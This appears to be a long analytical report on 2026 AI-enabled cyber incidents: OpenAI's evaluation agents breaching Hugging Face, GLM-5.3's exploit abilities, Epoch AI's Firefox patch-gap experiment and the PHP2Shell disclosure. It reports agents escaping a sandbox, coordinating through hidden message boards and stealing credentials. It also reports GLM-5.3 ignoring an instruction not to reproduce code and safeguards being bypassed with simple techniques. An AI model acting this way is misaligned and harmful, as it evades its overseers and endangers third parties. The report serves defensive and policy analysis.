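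The faster analysis may have helped most in identifying the source. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Together, these findings let the companies connect the two investigations that day. Neither company has said which of these clues GLM-5.2 found.

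By Hugging Face's own estimate, the release of GLM-5.2 saved it a few days of investigation. Without the model, which was only weeks old, the team could have tried an older open model or read more of the logs by hand, and it would probably have contained the attack at about the same time. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal in an attack where stolen credentials were still in use, but here the agents' activity on Hugging Face had already ended.

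### What a pre-approved account would have changed

Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if Anthropic had already verified it as a defender and relaxed the safeguards on its account. Programs such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak offer vetted defenders access to advanced models. With vetting, the provider knows that a request comes from a defender, which it can't determine from the text alone. Approval could also have given Hugging Face a stronger model, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind the best closed American models at cyber tasks.

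But a defender needs the approval before the attack starts. The agents took over much of Hugging Face's system in half a day, on a weekend, and an application sent that Saturday was unlikely to be approved in time. SANS, a security training organization, warns that "an exception process is not a fallback" and recommends that companies test a capable open model in advance. Hugging Face gives similar advice, which is sound even for a company with an approved account, because the provider could have an outage, change its rules or decide that a particular request falls outside the approval.

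The agents that took the keys to Hugging Face's network and cloud services could also have stolen the key to an approved account, and then used a strong model with a defender's permissions. To catch this, the provider would have to check where requests came from and whether they fit the customer's usual work. Using an approved account would also have meant sending the logs to the provider. For a company that can afford both, the best arrangement is probably an approved account for the hardest analysis and a tested local model for anything it cannot send out.

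### From one defender to defense in general

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a July letter in his newsletter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the incident "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". He is right about this defender. Whether the claim holds in general depends on how many defenders are in Hugging Face's position and how much open models help attackers. The incident provides no evidence about attackers who use open models, because this attack used closed ones. Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion than Ng, writing that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

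Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its staff know how to run large open models and it had the machines to do so at short notice. A small company with the same logs might have met the same refusals and been unable to run an open model instead. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, though its account of the refusals is specific enough that Anthropic could have disputed it.

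Delangue, Hugging Face's head, goes further and claims that stopping one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI, the AI risk organization where Papadatos works, considers this overstated. OpenAI's experience supports SaferAI's view. On July 5, its staff found that agents had taken over the package service. They blocked the vulnerable routes, and the tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents began to get out through a different flaw. Delangue's claim is strongest for repairs to shared software. JFrog, which makes the package service, has since fixed the flaw behind the escape, and the fix protects every customer that installs the update. But an attacker that can make thousands of attempts will often find another way in. GLM-5.2's work on the logs also mainly helped one victim.

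### A careful laboratory's accident

OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face. It was measuring how dangerous its models could be in order to design suitable safeguards, and it had a sandbox, monitoring tools and staff on call. It also had warnings for two months. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in the package service. By May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. After the break-in, the company noticed nothing suspicious until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

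Much of this history relies on OpenAI's own account. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, so their review does not test the company's account of the earlier warnings.

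Any vetting program would have approved OpenAI, so screening would not have prevented the accident. But because the models were closed, the company could withdraw them. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the known work that used the family of models responsible and locked away the weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training of the main model involved.

OpenAI also says that the safeguards around its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, the attack depended on running a capable model without those safeguards, and a downloaded model runs without them unless its user adds them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models involved, came out in July 2026. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one should match it between November 2026 and February 2027. That might not be enough to repeat the attack, because an internal model trained to be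 persistent and to cooperate with other agents carried out most of it. But developers of open models can train for those qualities too.

The law may do little to discourage such accidents. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. One reader of his blog replied that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. Buterin's liability proposal would not depend on intent. If it covered incidents short of a catastrophe, it could also apply to the owner of the outside server the agents used as a base, who had left an application on it open to anyone on the internet.

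## GLM-5.3: open weights close to the frontier in finding and exploiting software flaws

On August 14, 2026, a month after Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a successor that was much better at attacking software. Z.ai gave selected partners early access and held back the weights for about two weeks before publishing them. Since then, a government body, a rival laboratory, a security company and a research organization have tested the model.

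### What the two weeks were for

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for completing them. Only part of the model's cyber ability was unplanned, though Z.ai calls it "emergent" and reports that it grew faster than expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately had the model practice finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an item in Andrew Ng's newsletter, reports that the surprise was the model's skill at turning flaws into attacks. Its score on one test of that skill more than doubled, although Z.ai had not aimed for that.

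Z.ai said it needed the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters (2026). The safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

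Most of these protections apply only to Z.ai's own service, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people would modify or use the model once its weights were public. Z.ai also does not seem to have weakened the public version during the delay, since the model card for the published weights lists the same cyber scores as the launch announcement.

The safeguards were weak even on the hosted service. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build attacks on the Firefox browser. No provider refused, including Z.ai. The researchers framed the job as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

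Early access may have helped the partners more, but there seems to be no public count of what they found or repaired in those two weeks. CAISI puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, so the delay gave defenders only about an eighth more time to prepare. The delay also could not stop another company from training GLM-5.2 further in the same way, because that model had been public since June.

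### Finding a flaw and building an attack

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets somebody make the program do something its owner did not intend. Researchers usually prove a flaw is real by giving the program an input that makes it crash. An exploit is a working attack that makes the program obey the attacker, for instance by handing over a file or running commands. Writing an exploit is much harder than causing a crash because modern software limits what a compromised part can reach, so attackers often have to combine several flaws that work together reliably.

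Defenders mainly need to find flaws, because a developer who knows where a mistake is can fix it without an exploit. Attackers need exploits, so a jump in exploit-building helps them more than an equal jump in flaw-finding does. Defenders also use exploits to learn which flaws are dangerous, though, and sorting them takes a lot of work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators used their flaw-finding test to search for new flaws, they collected 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws by hand.

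Z.ai's scores come from three tests. In CyberGym, a model must find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error. ExploitBench has 41 tasks built on flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage on the way to a full exploit. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, measures how many of 869 attack-building tasks a model completes within a time limit.

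| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

Mythos 5 is Anthropic's Fable 5 without cyber safeguards, and only vetted organizations can use it. Reuters and Ng's newsletter attribute these scores to Mythos 5, while the model card lists them under Fable 5.

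GLM-5.3 ranks first on CyberGym, but it leads Mythos 5 by only about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran each task once, so a second run could easily reverse the order. All five models score within eight points of each other. On the exploit tests, which separate the models much better, GLM-5.3 scores far above the other open models and well below the closed ones.

Z.ai's method of counting time also exaggerates GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers adjusted the clock for the speed at which commercial services run each model, which is 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could write up to about 830,000 tokens in two hours, while Kimi K3 would need nearly six hours to write as many. When the models wrote roughly equal amounts of text, GLM-5.3 completed 1.5 times as many tasks as Kimi K3 (105 against 70). With two hours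 each, it completed almost three times as many. Speed matters to real attackers too, but they can make up for a slower model by running more copies at once.

### The outside tests

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. It estimated a four-month lag, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Trump administration's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When it tested the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The department therefore has reasons to emphasize both the dangers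 of Chinese models and the size of the American lead, though a short lag supports only the first.

Anthropic's researchers published their tests on September 29. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders in April. Chance could easily produce that difference. The 54.4% that Z.ai reported on the same test is much higher because it includes partial progress and combines the best results from three attempts at each task.

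On Anthropic's own, harder benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) gives 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Four successes are too few for a precise ranking, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the same tasks.

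The Anthropic researchers also worked with the model to find unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. In a separate test, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, turned two known Chrome flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40. Such exploits mainly endanger people who have not updated their browsers, but at that price an attacker can afford to try many known flaws.

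Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to offer its shares to the public. The company also wants regulation, and a dangerous open rival strengthens its case. But Anthropic gains nothing commercially by reporting that a model anyone can download nearly equals one it had considered too dangerous to sell. CAISI's estimate also supports the comparison, since four months separate Mythos Preview from GLM-5.3. However, Mythos Preview dates from April, and by September Anthropic's vetted customers had the stronger Mythos 5.

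Anthropic's conclusions about safeguards depend more on how the testers framed their requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Without such techniques, Tom's Hardware reports, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. After the researchers edited the weights to remove refusals, the model refused 6% of the time and could still do most of its normal work. Publishing the weights makes such edits possible, and two more weeks of safety training would not have changed the result.

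Tom's Hardware also objects that running an edited copy of GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power, but Epoch AI's researchers avoided this by renting access to the unedited model.

In October, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published its results for GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model attempted 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent steps, and completed three at least once. It refused none. Irregular had not seen an open model do better, but closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in different tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* (2026). Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.3 may be as much as eight months behind on long attacks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2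 also lagged further on whole attacks than on short tasks. Irregular's business benefits from worry about AI attacks, but its results make GLM-5.3 look weaker than Anthropic's results do.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can spot an alteration without understanding why it is dangerous. Sometimes the memory only confirmed what the model had already found, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. CyberGym also uses known flaws in public code, which is another reason to discount its scores.

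In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached the right answers. This matters for careless users as well as malicious ones, because a security team that lets such a model test the team's network has to trust the model to stay within the team's limits. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies of AI agents running on Chinese models that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions. None showed an agent escaping its operators' control, which OpenAI's agents did in July.

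### One month from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 that open models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and he linked to the GLM-5.3 launch. OpenAI sells closed models. Ng's newsletter suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing a July evaluation of Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI.

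That evaluation found Kimi K3 much weaker at exploitation than the best closed models. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any command, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, still gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% on this test, ahead of GLM-5.2, because models get credit for partial progress.

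The newsletter's argument was reasonable in August, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 have weakened it. Z.ai announced this open model a month after the Kimi K3 evaluation, and it completes the attack in about one attempt in eight on the same test. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is 1.7 times Kimi K3's, but that ratio greatly understates the change, because only GLM-5.3 finishes attacks. Anyone who tracks open models by their average scores could miss when the models become useful to attackers.

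### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and the fix reaching users. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix in its code before its developer, Mozilla, ships a version that contains it. The fix shows where the flaw was, and users of the current version still have it. Few attackers used to take advantage of this because building an exploit from a fix took time and expertise. Closed models had already begun to remove that obstacle. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

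Ament and colleagues tested whether a public model could do this for an attacker with little skill and limited money. They gave GLM-5.3 an offline copy of the browser environment, up to 48 hours for each attack, and only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. With the same access, an attacker could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

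Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. The total included building the test environment and trying out methods. An attacker who continued to more targets would spread that preparation cost over them, and one who obtained a finished setup from somebody else would pay only about $1,000 per attack. The preparation also required skilled people, so the experiment does not show that a novice could repeat it from scratch.

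GLM-5.3 could not have produced this result from memory, because Z.ai trained it before the September and October fixes existed. The six successes are not entirely independent, because every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with the same second flaw, which nobody had made public. Without that second flaw, Firefox's other protections would have stopped these attacks. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, so it is uncertain how often GLM-5.3 would succeed against later versions.

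Firefox now gets an update every week. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit for a new version, users who update promptly are exposed for about five days before the next one arrives, and slower users for longer. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, move fixes from test versions to the public release faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private is awkward for an open-source project, whose contributors usually review changes in public.

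The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. GLM-5.3 does well on ExploitBench, which also uses Chrome, but that benchmark covers only the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. An attack on a user also has to get past Chrome's other protections. Attacks on two popular browsers with similar update schedules thus had opposite results at about the same cost, so how much an open model helps an attacker depends heavily on how well the developer has built the target.

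Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might have broken Chrome. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, judging by Moonshot AI's own early scores. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights in early November. There seem to be no independent cyber tests of the released model yet, and Kimi K3's results are a poor guide to its abilities, given how much Z.ai gained from post-training alone.

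Nobody attacked a real user in the experiment. A criminal would also have to draw people to the page and avoid detection, and GLM-5.3 did neither. Epoch AI makes no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

### What defenders have gained so far

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a gain for defenders and opened a public record of the flaws its models had found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the total at 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Axios reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The company also launched an "Open Source Shield" program to audit selected projects and let maintainers scan their code with a GLM model.

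The count is Z.ai's own, and there appears to be no independent one. It also does not show how many of the flaws maintainers have confirmed or fixed. For comparison, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. If maintainers fixed the same share of Z.ai's findings, about 300 of the 2,436 would be fixed.

Z.ai's record is weak evidence for open release. The company found those flaws with its own models before it published GLM-5.3's weights. It could have scanned other people's projects and reported the results without releasing the weights, as Anthropic does with its closed models.

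Publishing the weights lets people work with the model without a company's approval, including those who cannot send private code to an outside service. The model card lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions that others have made for smaller machines. The download count includes repeated and automatic downloads, and it does not separate defenders from attackers. The week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so it is evidence that attackers use open tools but not that this release helped them.

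Epoch AI's report to Mozilla is a clear case of outsiders using GLM-5.3 for defense. It led to a fix for a browser with about 200 million users, but the researchers used the model through hosted services and did not need to download it.

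## October 2026: software flaws found faster than they were fixed

By October 2026, real attackers and defenders were using AI agents, as Epoch AI had in its Firefox experiment. So many serious flaws and break-ins became public that month that security workers called it "Black October". The largest case involved PHP, an open-source programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. Researchers using closed AI models had turned an old weakness in PHP into a way to take over those servers, and word of it began to spread online about a day before PHP's developers published a fix.

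### An old weakness in PHP

A developer noticed the weakness in 2024 while fixing problems that the security company Quarkslab had found in an audit of PHP. If PHP ran out of memory partway through a request, it could leave some of its internal data half prepared, and the cleanup that followed treated the data as complete. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), PHP's developers could not agree on one approach and turned to problems whose danger was already clear. The PHP Foundation, which pays people to work on the language, later called this a "structural failure".

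On July 30, 2026, the Californian security company Calif began another audit at the Foundation's request. It used tools from OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, which gives AI models to experts who look for flaws in open-source software. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década* (2026) reports that Calif's researcher Ryan Austin had found several routes to an attack by August 1. Calif told PHP on August 11, and OpenAI's researchers reported the same underlying cause that day. Calif sent a demonstration attack on August 14, and PHP confirmed a day later that it worked. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, filed its own report on August 24.

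These reports led to fixes for the memory problem from 2024 and for a related flaw. In the related flaw, PHP keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, so one visitor's request can interfere with the next. Either flaw could let a stranger run commands on the server without a password. Researchers nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell.

The finders named only closed AI models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif's discovery to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon alongside its own tool, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). PHP's developers also used closed models, including Claude Mythos, to check reports and test exploits.

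The finders disagree about how much the models contributed. Wiz claims that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. Austin says he used only models and tools that others could get, and he cautions that no model finds every flaw "with simple prompts". In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, security consultant Daniel Card says that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. The models probably helped most with the exploit, since PHP's developers had known about the weakness for two years without seeing how to attack it. But nobody seems to have put a skilled team on the problem full-time in 2024, so that comparison overstates what AI added.

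### The broken embargo

PHP's developers took 71 days to release a public fix after Calif's report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) attributes the delay to the difficulty of the repair, which required major changes to PHP's engine. The developers planned to publish on October 22 and shared the fix early, under embargo, with companies that distribute PHP so that users everywhere could update at once.

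The plan failed over four days. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of the attack attempts.

- October 17: Somebody using an anonymous connection tried the attack on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers.
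- October 20, about 15:00: The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, together with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score.
- October 20, 19:30: PHP issued a public warning and moved the release forward by a day.
- October 20, about 20:00: Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. It removed the video, but copies spread.
- October 21, about 02:00: The earliest of several attack demonstrations that Amazon found that day appeared.
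- October 21, 07:41: Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, released corrected copies of PHP more than six hours early.
- October 21, 14:00: PHP published the fix.

Amazon does not know how the attacker of October 17 learned about the flaw. Somebody on the list of early recipients may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently. An independent discovery would mean that attackers were searching as effectively as Calif and Wiz.

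A consultant who posted the identification numbers on the forum Hacker News apologized and said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release and said he had consulted other researchers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could find the flaw by comparing Chainguard's copies with the old version while everyone else waited. The Foundation's complaint is stronger, because Chainguard's early release protected its own users in a way that exposed everyone else.

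Early notice always risks a leak. Suppose each organization told about a flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 18%, and with 50 it is 64%. Telling fewer organizations lowers that chance but leaves more of them unprepared. OpenAI has since proposed that maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, notify organizations in stages. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) lists OpenAI's criteria for who should be told first: how many others an organization protects, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information.

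### Millions of attempts, a handful of confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before PHP's announcement. The count reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement and later millions, according to the company's chief executive. Without waiting to see whether the attempts had worked, the British government took 32 services offline, The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports, and Australia's cyber agency took down its own advice website.

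The attacks achieved little relative to these numbers. About three weeks after the fix, Card told ITPro that he knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. On November 19, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, and that the security company Dream had found dozens of compromised firewalls. More break-ins may come to light, since careful intruders try to stay hidden.

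The number is small partly because an attack on one PHP server rarely works on another without changes. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different server, which ran the software behind Wikipedia on an isolated network.

| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
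| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Failed; worked only in a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Failed | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Failed | Over 20 h | $4 |

Hacktron suggests that one reason mass attacks did not follow is that criminals mostly have open models, which are not yet good enough for this job. The test supports the claim that open models are not good enough, though with only one result per model on one target. It provides no evidence about which models criminals have. Hacktron also offers a simpler explanation, that stolen data is hard to sell and hackers risk prison.

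### Which models the incidents involved

The PHP flaws are the clearest example of flaws found with closed models. Microsoft's largest-ever update, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, is probably another, since the Center for AI Safety reports in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude apparently helped find many of them. GitLab, a service where programmers store and review code, fixed a flaw of the highest possible severity on the same day as PHP. Hacktron lists critical GitLab flaws among the recent finds by researchers with access to the best closed models.

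The attacks are harder to classify. A criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and another used a tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organizations, according to the newsletter's summary of Reuters and Microsoft reports. The summary doesn't identify the model used in either case. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, describes an attack that compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many AI models, but also doesn't name a model. Claims that AI was behind an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets are speculation.

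So the sorting comes out like this:

| Reported model | October cases |
|---|---|
| Closed | Discovery of PHP2Shell; many of Microsoft's 1,400 flaws, apparently; critical GitLab flaws, probably |
| Open-weight | No real attack in these accounts; Epoch AI's and Hacktron's tests only |
| None named | Break-ins at more than 100 companies; ARTEX; LiteLLM; French supermarkets |

The empty middle row is weak evidence that open models are harmless. Companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, can search their records for an attacker's account. Nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own machine, so investigators will tend to miss attacks that used one. The last row does not count against open models, because a criminal can also get a closed model to help by disguising the request.

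### Why more searching can help attackers, then defenders

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe predicted part of this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They used simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software flaws to examine what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, extra investment favors attackers while investment is low and favors defenders once it is high enough.

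Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability x. Attackers find about 100x flaws. Defenders have found and fixed a share x of those, which leaves attackers with about 100x(1−x) flaws they can use. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so attackers can use almost everything they find, but when both search thoroughly, defenders have already fixed most of it.

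That assumes defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only half, attackers keep 100x(1−x/2).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the attackers' stock of usable flaws rises to 25 and then falls to 9. If they fix only half, the stock keeps rising and defenders never gain the later advantage. If defenders fix a share f of what they find, the stock peaks when x reaches 1/(2f), so the later advantage appears only if f is more than one half. At f = 0.8, the stock peaks at about 31 flaws and has fallen to 25 when x is 0.9. By early November, Anthropic knew of fixes for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. At that rate, attackers would still be able to use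 80 of the 90 flaws they had found, though many of the reports were recent and the share fixed will grow.

These figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions that October's cases partly contradict. The calculation treats the two searches as independent, but Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and Wiz followed two weeks later. If similar models lead both sides to the same flaws, defenders do much better when repair is fast but only a little better when it is slow. If both sides always found the same flaws, attackers would hold no usable flaws when defenders fix everything, and 5, 25 and 45 when they fix half.

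The calculation also assumes both sides have equal ability, as they would under open release if open models didn't lag behind closed ones. If defenders instead use a closed model that finds 90% of the flaws and attackers use an open one that finds 50%, attackers hold 5 usable flaws when defenders fix everything they find, compared with 9 at equal ability. If defenders fix half, attackers hold 27.5, compared with 49.5. The lag cuts attackers' stock by the same proportion in both cases, but it leaves them with 4 fewer flaws in the first case and 22 fewer in the second. Releasing a model early therefore does more harm when repair is slow.

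The most doubtful assumption is that the stock of flaws is fixed at 100. Jake Williams, a security consultant, told WIRED that there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit", and Jason Clinton of Anthropic expects that security teams will have to hold on for about 18 months. Both forecasts can be right only if old flaws are removed faster than programmers write new ones. PHP's next regular security release, on November 19, fixed seven more critical flaws, according to Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws*, although several affect only unusual setups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubts that developers can patch every flaw and wants a different model of defense.

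### Remediation as the bottleneck

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI is moving the shortage in software security from finding flaws to remediation, which means confirming a flaw, writing the fix, shipping it and getting it installed. Before AI, the best-known prices in the field were for attacks, such as the $5 million to $7 million one broker offered for a secret way into an iPhone. Models have made it much cheaper to produce a suspected flaw, but turning one into a working attack or a fix still takes more work.

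Their cost model adds up the costs of five stages: identifying suspected flaws, checking them, showing how much damage they could do, preparing fixes, and reviewing and shipping them. To get the cost of an accepted fix, they leave out the damage stage and divide the remaining total by the number of flaws that turn out to be real.

An invented example shows why cheaper searching helps so little. A model produces 1,000 suspected flaws at $10 each, and 200 are real. People who cost $100 an hour spend one hour checking each suspected flaw and 15 hours repairing, reviewing and shipping a fix for each real one. Searching costs $10,000, checking $100,000 and fixing $300,000, for a total of $410,000, or $2,050 per fix. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost per fix falls by only 2%, to $2,005. If people respond to the lower price by generating 10,000 suspected flaws, of which 300 are real,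 checking alone costs $1 million and each fix costs almost $4,900. Better evidence for each suspected flaw would cut the checking time, which is why Pesoli and colleagues value tests and working demonstrations over long lists of suspected flaws.

Since July, PHP's developers had published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities, @IT reports, and had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). In mid-July, before Calif's audit, The PHP Foundation (2026) described "a very small team" that was struggling to keep up with reports, and it announced a new helper who would work a few hours a week. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the Foundation invites maintainers of other PHP software to forward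 large numbers of poor AI-generated reports to its security team, which adds to the Foundation's workload.

The Foundation uses AI to check reports and group those with a common cause, and AI can also write patches, but a person still decides on every change to PHP. That caution is reasonable because PHP runs most of the web and a bad fix can break millions of sites. The developers had hesitated since 2024 for the same reason.

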